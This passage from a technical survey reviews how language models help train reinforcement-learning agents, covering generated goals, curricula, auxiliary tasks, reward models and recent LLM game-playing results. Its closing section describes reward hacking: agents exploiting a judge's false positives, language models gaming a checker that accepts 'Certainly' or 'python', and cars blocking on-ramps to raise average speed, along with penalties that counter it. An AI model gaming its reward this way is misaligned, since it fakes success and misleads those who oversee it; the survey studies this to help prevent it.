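In the second test, Housekeep, a simulated robot tidies a room by moving five misplaced objects to suitable places. The language model answered yes or no to whether each object suited each place. It rejected 88% to 94% of the unsuitable places in the four rooms. It recognised 86% and 88% of the suitable ones in the first two rooms, but only 50% and 67% in the others. Some of these errors concerned matters of taste, such as whether a vase belongs on the living-room table.

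During the first phase, ELLM placed more objects correctly than the novelty-seeking methods in three of the four rooms. Its lead was much larger in the two rooms where the language model recognised more of the suitable places. Continuing to train the same network worked better here than in Crafter, probably because the suggested goals were almost the same as the final task.

### Writing the goals as code

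ELLM needs new goals from the language model at every step, which is slow. At 0.02 seconds per query, the queries for a run of five million steps would take more than 27 hours. Du and colleagues avoided most of this delay by storing and reusing answers.

In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead had DeepSeek-R1 write a program that reads a description of the scene and returns three goals with priorities. The language model then only has to update the priorities every two million steps. The agent's network receives the goals as an extra input. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, lists the actions relevant to each goal, and their system, SGRL, can block all the others. This filter has no effect at the start of training, is strictest 40% of the way through and has no effect in the last fifth.

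The table shows results after five million steps in Craftax-Classic, a much faster version of Crafter. The score combines the success rates on all 22 achievements, giving extra weight to rare ones. Depth is the furthest level the agent reached in the eight-level hierarchy of achievements. AdaRefiner uses feedback from the agent to improve the language model's goals.

| Method | Score | Depth | Steps per second |
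|---|---|---|---|
| SGRL | 33.8 | 8 | 1,850 |
| AdaRefiner | 28.5 | 7 | 30 |
| ELLM | 28.4 | 6 | 90 |
| PPO, no language model | 24.8 | 6 | 13,530 |

SGRL was the only method that learned to collect a diamond within five million steps. Qi and colleagues put ELLM and AdaRefiner at some disadvantage by limiting them to one query every 200 steps to save time and money.

SGRL takes about 45 minutes to run five million steps, and PPO could run about 37 million in that time. Someone with a slow robot would care most about the number of steps, but someone with a fast simulator might do as well by running PPO for longer, though the published comparison doesn't settle this.

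Following the language model too closely also limited the agent. SGRL scored 43.9 after ten million steps. A version that kept the filter strict throughout learned quickly at first but ended at 38.5, slightly below the 40.0 of a version with no filter. Removing the goal priorities lowered the score to 35.3, so they mattered more than the filter.

### Choosing what to practise

A curriculum decides which tasks an agent practises, and when. A common method favours tasks on which the agent's success rate has recently changed, since a change suggests that the agent is learning. *MAGELLAN* (2025) applies this idea to agents that are themselves language models. But until the agent first succeeds at the task that matters, its success rate on that task stays at 0 and gives no guidance.

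Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, addressed this problem in Craftax, a larger game based on Crafter. They wrote 256 goals and asked a language model, before training, which ones would help the agent learn which others. Each link from one goal to another has a strength C between 0 and 1. If only one target goal matters, the estimated benefit of practising another goal is

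D = the largest value of κⁿ × C₁ × C₂ × … × Cₙ over all paths to the target

where n is the number of links in the path and κ reduces the value of longer paths. Suppose the target is to have 64 pieces of wood, and the model links 16 pieces to 32 and 32 to 64, each with a strength of 0.8. With κ at 0.9, the benefit is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for practising 32 pieces and 0.72² = 0.52 for 16.

The system multiplies this benefit by the agent's recent progress on the goal, so it favours goals that are both useful and currently learnable. It reserves a tenth of the practice for goals the agent hasn't learned but seems ready for, based on the language model's list of prerequisite skills.

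After about 1.5 billion steps, agents trained this way entered the dungeon in 44% of episodes, collected 64 pieces of wood in 17% and placed a furnace in 79%. Agents trained using recent progress alone did so in 2%, 0% and 0%. On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the two methods ended up about equal, but agents learned faster with the language model's advice. Agents that practised only the target had a success rate of 0% on all four.

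Part of the gap comes from a weak baseline. When only the target goal counts, the version without the language model treats the other 255 goals as equally useful. Pappalardo and colleagues also tested a version that randomly swapped the goals in the model's network of links. This version kept some of the benefit, but in its successful dungeon and furnace runs, the shuffled links happened to favour a real prerequisite, such as getting a wooden pickaxe before a furnace.

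The language model helped less when all 256 goals counted equally. With its advice, an ordinary agent learned slightly faster but ended at about the same level as without it. An agent that could reuse its behaviour for one goal while pursuing another reached 31.3% average success with the advice and 25.5% without it.

A language model can also write the whole sequence of practice tasks, or curriculum, but the result may be too simple, too long or poorly matched to the final task. *CRAFT* (2025), a system for teaching several robots to work together, therefore generates several curricula for a task such as lifting a pot. It then prompts the language model again to merge the best parts.

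### Building practice levels

In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) had a language model, Qwen3-235B, write entire practice levels for Craftax. The model receives the agent's success rates and the description of an earlier level that the agent has mostly mastered, then writes code for a new level. Early levels might provide better equipment or a nearby workbench, and later ones remove this help.

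Finishing a level earns a bonus of at least twice the agent's expected return in the real game. Craftax already rewards simple things like eating, and with a smaller bonus the agent would collect those rewards and ignore the level's goal. The language model then couldn't distinguish levels that were too hard from levels whose goal the agent hadn't pursued.

The agent spent 20% of its training in the real game and the rest on practice levels. After two billion steps in total, its average return in the real game was 48.55, compared with 41.59 for the best baseline, which had trained only in the real game. The agent made iron armour in 47% of episodes, while the best baseline did so in 15%. It also defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, which no baseline did.

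The practice was worthwhile only when it suited the agent. When the language model wrote levels without information about the agent's progress, the agent's return was 41.12, about the same as when it trained only in the real game. When the model chose goals but couldn't change the levels, the return was 42.82.

This last result differs from that of Pappalardo and colleagues, whose agents gained a lot from a good choice of goals alone. The main reward probably explains the difference. Their agents received a reward only for completing the current goal, while Craftax's own reward already leads an agent through most of the early achievements, so extra goals add much less.

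### Learning other tasks from the same experience

An agent can also learn extra tasks without taking any steps specifically for them. For example, an agent learning to make tea finds out where the fridge is, which helps it fetch a cold drink too. *Exploiting Contextual Structure to Generate Useful Auxiliary Tasks* (Quartey, Shah and Konidaris, 2023) presents TaskExplore, a system based on this idea.

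TaskExplore starts from a task written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what must happen and in what order. For example, ◇(cabinet ∧ ◇fridge) means "eventually reach the cabinet, and after that eventually reach the fridge". GPT-3.5 writes a description of every object in the house, and a second model turns each description into an embedding. The system groups similar objects and creates new tasks by replacing objects in the formula with others from the same group. Embedding the descriptions worked better than embedding the names alone, which gave the kitchen and bathroom cabinets embeddings that were too similar.

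The agent always acts to solve the main task, but it keeps separate Q-values for each new task and updates them all after every step. Suppose the main task is to reach the cabinet and then the fridge, and a new task replaces the fridge with the stove. If the agent passes the stove after visiting the cabinet, the reward is 0 in the update for the main task and 1 in the update for the new task.

Quartey and colleagues tested this in a simulated house, using cooking as the main task and 20 auxiliary tasks generated by a language model. The agent learned more of the generated tasks than of 20 randomly chosen tasks of the same length. It also learned the generated tasks better when it pursued the main task than when it moved at random, because cooking kept it in the kitchen, where most of the relevant objects were.

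Learning the extra tasks didn't harm the main one, which makes sense because they never determined the agent's actions. For the same reason, they didn't help the agent explore. TaskExplore gives the agent additional skills that could be useful later, but it doesn't make the main task easier to learn.

### Predicting a description of the situation

When the auxiliary task is a prediction, training usually minimises a combined loss:

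L = L_RL + β L_aux

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, L_aux measures the errors in the predictions and β sets how much those errors count. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) established this approach with the UNREAL agent, a single network trained to play the game, predict the next reward and change parts of the screen.

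The extra loss is most useful while rewards are rare, because it gives the network something to learn from at every step. It can also pull the network in the wrong direction. Suppose one shared weight w should be 1 for the main task and 0 for the prediction, so that the loss is (w − 1)² + βw². The loss is lowest at w = 1 / (1 + β), which is 0.91 for β = 0.1 and 0.5 for β = 1. In *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning*, a study of image classification, Goldfeder, So and Lipson (2025) likewise warn that badly chosen tasks can harm the main one.

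Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to predict a short text about their own situation. The text has five lines:

- the agent's position and the direction it faces
- the goal
- the current subgoal
- the last action, and whether it brought the agent closer to success
- what the agent is carrying

STRAT doesn't use a language model, because fixed rules in the simulator fill in the text. The agent's own value estimates determine whether an action counts as progress. The agent has to predict the correct text, which it never receives as input, and the prediction isn't needed after training.

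On 60 small grid tasks, with ten runs each, the researchers compared STRAT with the same PPO agent without the extra loss. The agent sees only a small area in front of it, isn't told the goal or the rules, and gets a reward only at the end of a successful episode.

| Difficulty (15 tasks each) | What the agent must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Reach or hold an object already in the grid | Both methods succeed |
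| Medium | Make an object first, then reach or hold it | STRAT better on all 15 |
| Hard | Make an object and put it beside another | STRAT better on 40%, both fail on the rest |
| Hardest | Line objects up to make a new one | Both fail |

The prediction therefore helped most on tasks that were too hard for PPO but still solvable. It couldn't replace exploration on the hardest tasks, where agents rarely found a reward.

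The agent's return depended heavily on which facts it predicted. On a medium task that Nasir and colleagues examined closely, agents that predicted only the goal and subgoal ended with a return of around 0.1, while agents that predicted only their position and the effect of their last action did well. This fits the researchers' view that a prediction helps most when it matters for the task and the agent can't read the answer from what it currently sees. To know its position, the agent has to remember how it got there. The goal stays the same throughout a task, so a network trained on that task can memorise it.

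STRAT's labels contain information that the PPO agent never gets, such as exact positions, and this may account for much of the improvement. Nasir and colleagues didn't test whether the agent would learn as well if it predicted the same facts in numbers instead of words. A language model would add little to the labels themselves, since the simulator's rules need less computation and are always correct. It might be more useful for deciding which facts to predict, a choice the researchers based on a theory of how people navigate.

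## Does a language model let an agent handle tasks it was not trained on?

Many papers on language models and agents call their results zero-shot, meaning that the reward, the agent's policy or the language model itself handles a new task without training on it. In two of the four common uses of the term, the agent still has to practise the new task.

| What works without training on the task | What is new at test time | What the agent still learns |
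|---|---|---|
| A language model writes the reward | The task | Its whole behaviour, usually from scratch |
| A trained reward model scores the attempts | The instruction, and often the movements it requires | How to do the task, through practice |
| A trained policy follows the instruction | The instruction | Nothing, because it has already trained on many related tasks |
| A language model chooses the actions | The whole task | Nothing, though the model may keep notes |

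Eureka belongs in the first row. GPT-4 writes a reward for each task without seeing examples for it, but every agent then needs a full training run.

Test tasks also differ in how new they are. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains on NetHack and uses MiniHack as a zero-shot test, but MiniHack keeps NetHack's mechanics.

### Rewards with reusable parts

In *ARM-FM* (Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes each reward as a reward machine, a small automaton whose states are the stages of a task. In the key-and-door grid, the stages could be finding the key, opening the door and walking to the goal. GPT-4o writes short Python functions that detect events, such as picking up the key. An event can move the machine to another stage and give the agent a reward in addition to the task's own reward. Over several rounds, a second model criticises the design and GPT-4o revises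 it.

Each stage comes with an instruction in words, and the agent receives the embedding of the current instruction along with its observation. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar embeddings, so what the agent learns for one can help with the other.

With these rewards, a DQN agent learned three hard MiniGrid tasks almost perfectly in three runs each, while the baselines made no progress. One of them was BlockedUnlockPickup, where success stayed below 1% with the reward code from the study by Wang and colleagues. The two studies used different language models and learning algorithms, so the reward machine may not explain the whole difference.

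GPT-4o often needed help from a person. For the UnlockPickup task, its first design left out what happens when the agent drops the key. After a person pointed this out, GPT-4o added a transition back to the earlier stage with a reward of −0.1, which cancels the 0.1 reward for picking up the key. On KeyCorridor, a person suggested rewards for entering new rooms. On all the robot-arm tasks, a person rescaled the rewards because the original values led the arm to grasp an object without moving it. DoorKey, BlockedUnlockPickup and a Minecraft-like search for a diamond needed no corrections.

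*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* describes the underlying problem as a gap between understanding a task and computing a reward for it. The instruction "Keep the object stable" is clear to a reader, but a reward function could define stability as little rotation, a steady contact force or little visible movement.

With ARM-FM, an agent trained on two tasks also completed a third without further training. It received a new reward machine for the third task, whose stages resembled those it had already learned. The demonstration used single examples, so it doesn't show how often such transfer works. Transfer also requires every stage to resemble a familiar one. An agent that has never opened a door wouldn't learn how from a new reward machine.

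### One reward model for new robot tasks

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model that uses video of a robot's attempt to estimate its progress on any instruction. For each robot setup, they trained it on about five demonstrations each of 15 to 20 tasks, plus about 356,000 episodes from the Open X-Embodiment collection.

The examples of failure came from playing successful videos partly backwards. Suppose a video has ten frames and the rewinding starts after frame 6. The correct progress values rise from 0.1 to 0.6, then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 as the earlier frames reappear in reverse. A video of a robot grasping a cup then looks like the robot grasped the cup and dropped it. The model also learns to output 0 when the video and the instruction don't match.

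The researchers then pre-trained a policy on the demonstrations, using these progress estimates as rewards. For a new task, the robot receives only an instruction and practises with rewards from the same model.

ReWiND reached a 79% success rate on eight unseen tasks in the Meta-World simulator after 100,000 steps of practice, compared with about 40% for the best alternative reward model. These figures leave out the best and worst quarters of the results. The policy almost never succeeded before practice, so ReWiND's reward transferred to the new tasks but its behaviour didn't. The new tasks were also fairly similar to the training tasks. For example, the agent was tested on closing a door after training on opening one.

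An hour of practice raised a real two-armed robot's average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. Two of the tasks, separating cups and folding a towel, were familiar. The other three added visual clutter, a new arrangement of objects or an unusual instruction, such as putting "the fruit-colored object" in a box. A person reset the scene after each attempt and told the system when the robot had succeeded.

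The reward model also depended heavily on demonstrations from the robot's own surroundings. In a test of how well it ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts, where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.82 with the demonstrations and 0.18 without them. So although ReWiND can save the work of demonstrating each new task, somebody still has to collect demonstrations for each new robot or workplace.

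Practice didn't always help. When the pre-trained policy confidently performed the wrong task, unlearning that behaviour took too long.

### A policy that follows new instructions

The LLaRP agent, by contrast, gets no practice on the test tasks. In *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*, Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) built the agent's policy around LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They kept LLaMA's weights fixed and trained two small networks, one that turns camera images into a form LLaMA can process and one that turns LLaMA's output into a choice of action.

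The agent trained with PPO on 150,000 instructions for moving objects around simulated houses, and received rewards for finishing a task or part of one. The test used 1,000 new instructions in unseen houses. Some reworded a familiar task, for instance by calling an apple "the round red fruit". Others required new behaviour, such as putting an apple in the fridge only if the fridge is open.

| Method | All new instructions | New wording | New behaviour |
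|---|---|---|---|
| LLaRP | 42% | 38% | 45% |
| Smaller policy that reads the instruction through a language model | 25% | 23% | 28% |
| ChatGPT planning without training | 22% | 21% | 23% |
| LLaRP's design without pre-training | 17% | 16% | 18% |

The last row suggests that LLaMA's pre-training made a large difference, although the model in that row was also smaller, with 2 billion parameters. ChatGPT couldn't see the images, so its result understates what a language model could do alone.

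Most of the trained agents, including LLaRP, succeeded nearly every time on the training instructions, even in new houses, so the new instructions caused the failures. All methods did poorly at moving three objects, having moved at most two in training. LLaRP then learned these tasks almost perfectly in 500,000 steps of further training, a third of what the smaller policy needed.

LLaRP also picks from 70 ready-made skills, such as "pick up the apple" or "go to the sofa", instead of controlling the robot's joints. The simulator carries out any valid skill automatically, so the results are about understanding instructions and planning. An actual robot would still need to learn the skills.

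### Acting directly or training an agent

A language model that can write a reward might also be able to act. In their 2024 study of rewards from language models, Klissarov and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose actions directly, with worked examples in its prompt and several rounds of self-criticism. They compared it with agents trained on feedback from less capable open models.

GPT-4o matched the trained agents on web tasks but did worse in Wordle, in NetHack and with a simulated robot arm, despite being the stronger model. But the trained agents had the advantage of being able to practise.

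To find out why GPT-4o struggled, the researchers tested whether a language model could predict the next observation. It was right 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and 0% in NetHack. The NetHack score is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the next screen can depend on hidden rooms and random events, and an expert player would often get it wrong too.

Fine-tuning also worked better when the model gave feedback than when it chose actions. On a task where the robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, agents trained on the model's feedback succeeded only 15% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on about 100 captioned images raised the success rate considerably and hardly affected its general abilities. Fine-tuning it to choose actions instead brought no significant improvement without a loss of earlier knowledge.

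### Current models play much better

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won a complete game of NetHack on its third attempt, in 37,140 game turns. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes this as apparently the first recorded win by a language-model agent. The model played through a text terminal and wrote its own harness, the software that connects a model to a game and stores its notes. Kenny had built a harness by hand in January, but the models available then struggled at the game.

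By comparison, the agents trained with ONI's rewards reached only the early part of NetHack. In a game like this, where a player can read the situation as text and take time to think, a separately trained agent no longer has a clear advantage in how far it gets.

One win doesn't show that a model can win regularly. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) argues that the wins so far, including GPT-6 Astra's, relied on lucky dungeons and easy characters. GPT-6 Astra played a Valkyrie, a common choice for beginners. In the card game Slay the Spire, the best models win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest (Chen, 2026, *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*). A few months earlier, the best models could barely win at all.

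A model that acts without training can still learn from experience. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a complete log of their past actions and observations, which the models could search with code. The weights stay the same, but the model can look up what killed it in an earlier game. In NetHack, the best progress score was 25.7% for a single game and 40.8% within a series of five games.

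A score of 25.7% means that human players who got equally far went on to win 25.7% of the time. All five games in a series used the same dungeon, so part of the gain may come from remembering where things were rather than from getting better at NetHack.

Minecraft, the game that inspired Crafter, remains harder. Tom's Hardware reports in *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* that GPT-6 Astra farmed potatoes for hours after an explosion killed its character during a 141-hour test. It got further than any earlier AI system but didn't finish the game.

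The interface can make a game much easier. *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) describes the model clearing a starting zone in 40 minutes without dying. The model read files of quest information and the data sent by the game's server instead of looking at the screen. An agent that receives a monster's coordinates does not have to find the monster in an image.

### Where a trained agent still has an advantage

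Large models are slow and expensive players. GPT-6 Astra took 24 hours and $571 to complete Portal, a puzzle game that most people finish in a few hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. For a single playthrough, this may well be cheaper than designing a reward and training an agent. But a thousand playthroughs would cost $571,000 at the same rate, while a small trained network costs almost nothing to run again.

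Methods that play many games quickly also benefit from a fast simulator. Ryan and colleagues at Antithesis, a software-testing company, used its search system on NetHack. The system finds a winning sequence of actions within five minutes for nearly 80% of dungeons. It searches through many possible games, so its success rate isn't comparable to that of a player with one life, but the result shows how much a designer can gain from many fast attempts.

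A large model can also help a smaller one play games. In *AutoMem* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 improve the memory tools and training of a 32-billion-parameter model, which then plays Crafter, MiniHack and NetHack itself.

A trained policy has the clearest advantage in fine motor control. ReWiND's real robot took about 50,000 steps in an hour, or 14 per second. A language model that needed one second per action would be 14 times too slow. Text also contains little about how to move individual joints, as Yu and colleagues noted in 2023.

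Even policies trained specifically for robots often need practice on a new task. In the RoboReward experiments, the robot arm rarely succeeded at two unfamiliar tasks until it had practised them using the reward model's scores. A language model can plan which object to move, but a robot still needs a trained controller to move it.

### New tasks and familiar ones

A language model may do well on a test because its training data included the task or its solution, which is called contamination. Contamination is hard to rule out for popular games, though what a model could have memorised differs from game to game.

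NetHack generates a new dungeon for each game, so a model can't memorise the route. But the game's rules, strategy guides and source code are public, and Kenny calls GPT-6 Astra's run "open book, including the source". The win is strong evidence that the model can apply known rules over a very long game. It is much weaker evidence of how the model would cope with unknown rules, though this hardly matters to someone who only wants an agent that plays NetHack.

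Changing the rules of a familiar game can help separate a language model's ability to use new rules from its recall of old ones. Klissarov and colleagues changed the meaning of the colours in Wordle to make a game they called Eldrow. The model's judgements of progress were very accurate in Wordle but matched the true values very poorly in Eldrow. Adding hints about the new rules to the prompt restored the match. The model could use new rules when the prompt supplied them, but by default it relied on the rules it had learned in training.

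ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. The score depends on efficiency as well as success, so a model that takes 100 actions to finish a level that a person finishes in 50 gets (50/100)², or 25%, for that level. Fox and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 97.4% on the 25 public games when they counted the better of two runs. The model sometimes wrote its own simulator of a game, replayed its past actions in it and corrected the simulator's rules where its predictions were wrong.

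Public games can end up in training data, so results on unpublished ones are more convincing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on the benchmark's semi-private games, at a cost of $26,000. In this test, the model could carry forward only the notes it saved. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) repeats a much higher figure from OpenAI's launch, 99.9%. The difference could come from the harness, the games or both, so it doesn't measure contamination. Even the lower score shows that a current model can work out many unfamiliar rules by playing, without relying on memorised strategy guides.

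The same caution applies to rewards. MiniGrid's code is public, so the training data of GPT-4o, which wrote a reward machine for DoorKey, may have included that task and perhaps someone's shaping reward for it. Castanver and colleagues also had open models write reward machines for 1,000 randomly generated tasks, where copying a known solution is much less likely. Larger models wrote correct reward machines more often, but another language model judged whether they were correct, and the researchers trained agents on only a few of these tasks.

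## What happens when an agent optimises a flawed reward from a model?

Researchers usually check a model's rewards on existing behaviour, such as recorded games or videos of robots, but training then changes the behaviour. An agent repeats whatever earned a high reward, so if the model overrates something rare, the agent may do it more and more often, until the model's error accounts for most of the reward.

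*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulation, where a few self-driving cars travel among human drivers and the aim is to keep everyone's commute short. The reward is the average speed of all vehicles, which seems sensible because faster traffic normally means shorter commutes. But the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps stopped completely. Average speed had tracked commuting time only because human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely.

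### Most early rewards can be mistakes

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures. If the agent succeeds in 1% of episodes, 10,000 episodes contain 100 successes, and the judge accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 495 of the 9,900 failures. Only 90 of the 585 rewarded episodes, or about 15%, are real successes.

| Agent's success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Real successes among rewarded episodes |
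|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

Although the judge's error rates are the same in every row, its rewards are least trustworthy early in training, when the agent rarely succeeds and most needs guidance. A test set with equal numbers of successes and failures corresponds to the last row, so testing the judge on it would not reveal the problem.

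When an agent succeeds in only 1% of attempts, reducing the judge's false positives helps far more than reducing its false negatives. If the judge accepted every true success, the share of accepted attempts that are real successes would rise only from 15% to 17%. If it instead accepted 0.5% of failures rather than 5%, that share would rise to 65%, or to 55% even if it also rejected four in ten true successes.

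The harm depends on how the system uses the rewards. If it copies accepted episodes, as VLAW does, about 85% of the episodes it copies at first will be failures. Reinforcement learning instead compares average rewards. In the example, a success gets 0.9 on average and a failure 0.05, so the reward still favours success. Whether it continues to do so during training depends on which failures the judge accepts.

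### Random, constant and exploitable errors

Random errors are unrelated to what the agent did, apart from whether it succeeded. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed their effect on language models trained with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. In their analysis, the outcome depends on

J = share of successes accepted − share of failures accepted

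If J is positive, the model learns to give correct answers. If J is zero, the reward doesn't push it either way, and if J is negative, the model gets worse. In an experiment on Python programming with artificial errors, the model also switched from improving to getting worse as J fell below zero.

In the example above, J is 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, so random errors would slow learning without stopping it. In the formula, learning speed is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Learning would therefore be about 36% as fast as with a perfect judge at a 1% success rate, and 85% as fast at a 50% success rate.

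A constant bias can be harmless. If a judge adds 0.2 to every final score and all episodes have the same length, the differences between episodes stay the same. But if the judge adds 0.2 at every step, an agent that can prolong its episodes will collect more reward by doing so, as with the reward flooding in model-written code.

Exploitable errors depend on the agent's behaviour, so the agent can learn to cause them. If the 5% of failures that the judge accepts are all cases where a robot's gripper stops just above the object, a test on the same episodes would still measure a 5% false-positive rate. But a robot that always stops there gets a reward of 1 every time, while one that always succeeds gets 0.9 on average. Stopping short is therefore the better policy under this reward, and once the robot has learned it, the judge accepts 100% of its failures.

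Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced errors of this kind in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker that had the correct answers, and introduced one fault into the checker at a time.

| Fault in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Makes random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
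| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower learning, until the model drops the format |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Accuracy rises, then stalls |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to almost zero |

With the third fault, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, which left the model almost nothing to learn from. The two keywords had different effects because "Certainly" just became the first word of mostly correct reasoning, while "python" led the model to write something that looked like code and make up its output.

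The checker's error rate before training did not predict these results. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker made very few false positives at first. In one comparison, a checker that accepted wrong answers unevenly around the correct one made accuracy collapse, while a symmetrical version with more errors only made it stall.

### False positives in games

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied rewards from vision-language models in Crafter, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and a MiniGrid task with a long sequence of instructions. The reward was the similarity between an embedding of the agent's behaviour and an embedding of an instruction written by an expert. The researchers had fine-tuned the models on expert play from each game.

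Of the two reward systems, Pixl2R bases its reward only on the current image, and the other is a version of ELLM with fixed instructions. Agents trained with either one scored lower in all three games than agents trained on the task's reward alone. In Crafter, agents trained with the ELLM version scored 10.8, compared with 16.8 for the task's reward alone. Du and colleagues' better results for ELLM came from their modified version of Crafter.

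Huang and colleagues tested what the similarity measure missed by reversing videos, negating instructions, swapping the order of steps and cutting out steps. The videos and instructions no longer matched, but they still received high scores. If the instruction is to pick up a tool and then fix a machine, such a measure may reward an agent that only picks up the tool. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards in large parts of the room, even for falling off cliffs.

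The researchers then compared the two kinds of error, using a reward function with access to the correct subgoals. In one version, they removed some of the correct rewards. In the other, they kept them all and added one-off rewards of 0.1 at a chosen share of locations on the map. The false rewards did more harm than the missing ones, but the comparison may not have been fair, because 10% of the locations on a map is many more places than 10% of a short list of subgoals.

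They also give a theoretical argument that treats the model's reward as an estimate of a state's value. Overestimates can raise the upper limit on how far the agent falls short of the best policy, while underestimates do not. Because this is only an upper limit, it doesn't prove that false positives always do more harm. It also doesn't contradict Wiewiora's case for high starting values, because those fade with experience, while the agent receives a false reward each time it returns to the same state, unless the system limits it.

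Their remedy, BiMI, gives a reward only once per instruction, and only if the similarity is above a threshold. They set the threshold using known successes, so that the judge still accepts a chosen share of them. The reward is

max(1 − f, 0)

where f is the share of steps in the previous round of training on which the judge thought the agent had fulfilled this instruction. If the judge detected "climb the ladder" on 2% of steps, the next detection earns 0.98. If it detected it on 60% of steps, the next one earns 0.4.

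| Rewards used in training | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Task and novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Task and Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Task and Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Task, Pixl2R and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Task, Pixl2R with BiMI, and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI tripled the MiniGrid score, and most of that gain came from the threshold and the one-time reward. Combined with the novelty bonus, it also gave by far the best result in Montezuma's Revenge. These results support being strict about rewards. But on MiniGrid, the combination was only slightly better than the novelty bonus alone, and in Crafter it was much worse than using no vision-language model. One possible reason is that BiMI also reduces the reward for instructions the agent really does fulfil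 often.

### A definition of reward hacking

Defining reward hacking formally is harder than it looks. If a designer rewarded the exact opposite of the goal, performance would fall, but few people would call this hacking, since the reward was never a reasonable substitute. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare everything with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Their definition has two parts:

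- In the states and actions that occur under the base policy, the substitute reward, called the proxy, has a positive correlation r with the true reward.
- A policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning. Motif's agent, which hallucinated the Oracle instead of finding it, would probably not meet it, because agents trained without Motif never found the Oracle either.

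The definition leads to a guarantee. If gains are measured in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

Here χ² measures how much the new policy's states and actions differ from those of the base policy. It is the sum of m²/b over all state-action pairs, minus 1, where m and b are the shares of time the new and base policies spend on each pair, with later steps counting less.

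Suppose r is 0.8 and a new policy raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true reward rises by at least (2 − 0.6 × 2) / 0.8 = 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 25, this lower bound is −1.25 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward during training, which discourages the agent from moving far into unfamiliar situations.

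Developers who train language models on human feedback commonly use a different penalty, the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities of each action. This penalty can miss small changes that add up over many actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked similar to the base policy action by action, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in the states the two policies reach detects this.

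χ² also reacts more strongly to rare situations. If a policy spends half its time in a situation that takes up 1% of the base policy's time, KL is about 1.6 and χ² about 24. If the base policy's share is 0.1%, KL rises to only 2.8, but χ² rises to 249.

The table shows the true reward (higher is better) in four simulations. In the tomato task, the proxy gives a robot extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where it sees all the plants as watered.

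| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone was disastrous in all four tasks, while optimising it with a χ² penalty beat the base policy each time. However, the researchers report results for whichever of several penalty strengths did best on the true reward, which a designer wouldn't normally have. People had also written these four proxies by hand. In a fifth test, a small reward model trained a language model, and a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The larger model's score fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without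 a penalty and rose to 16.9 with χ².

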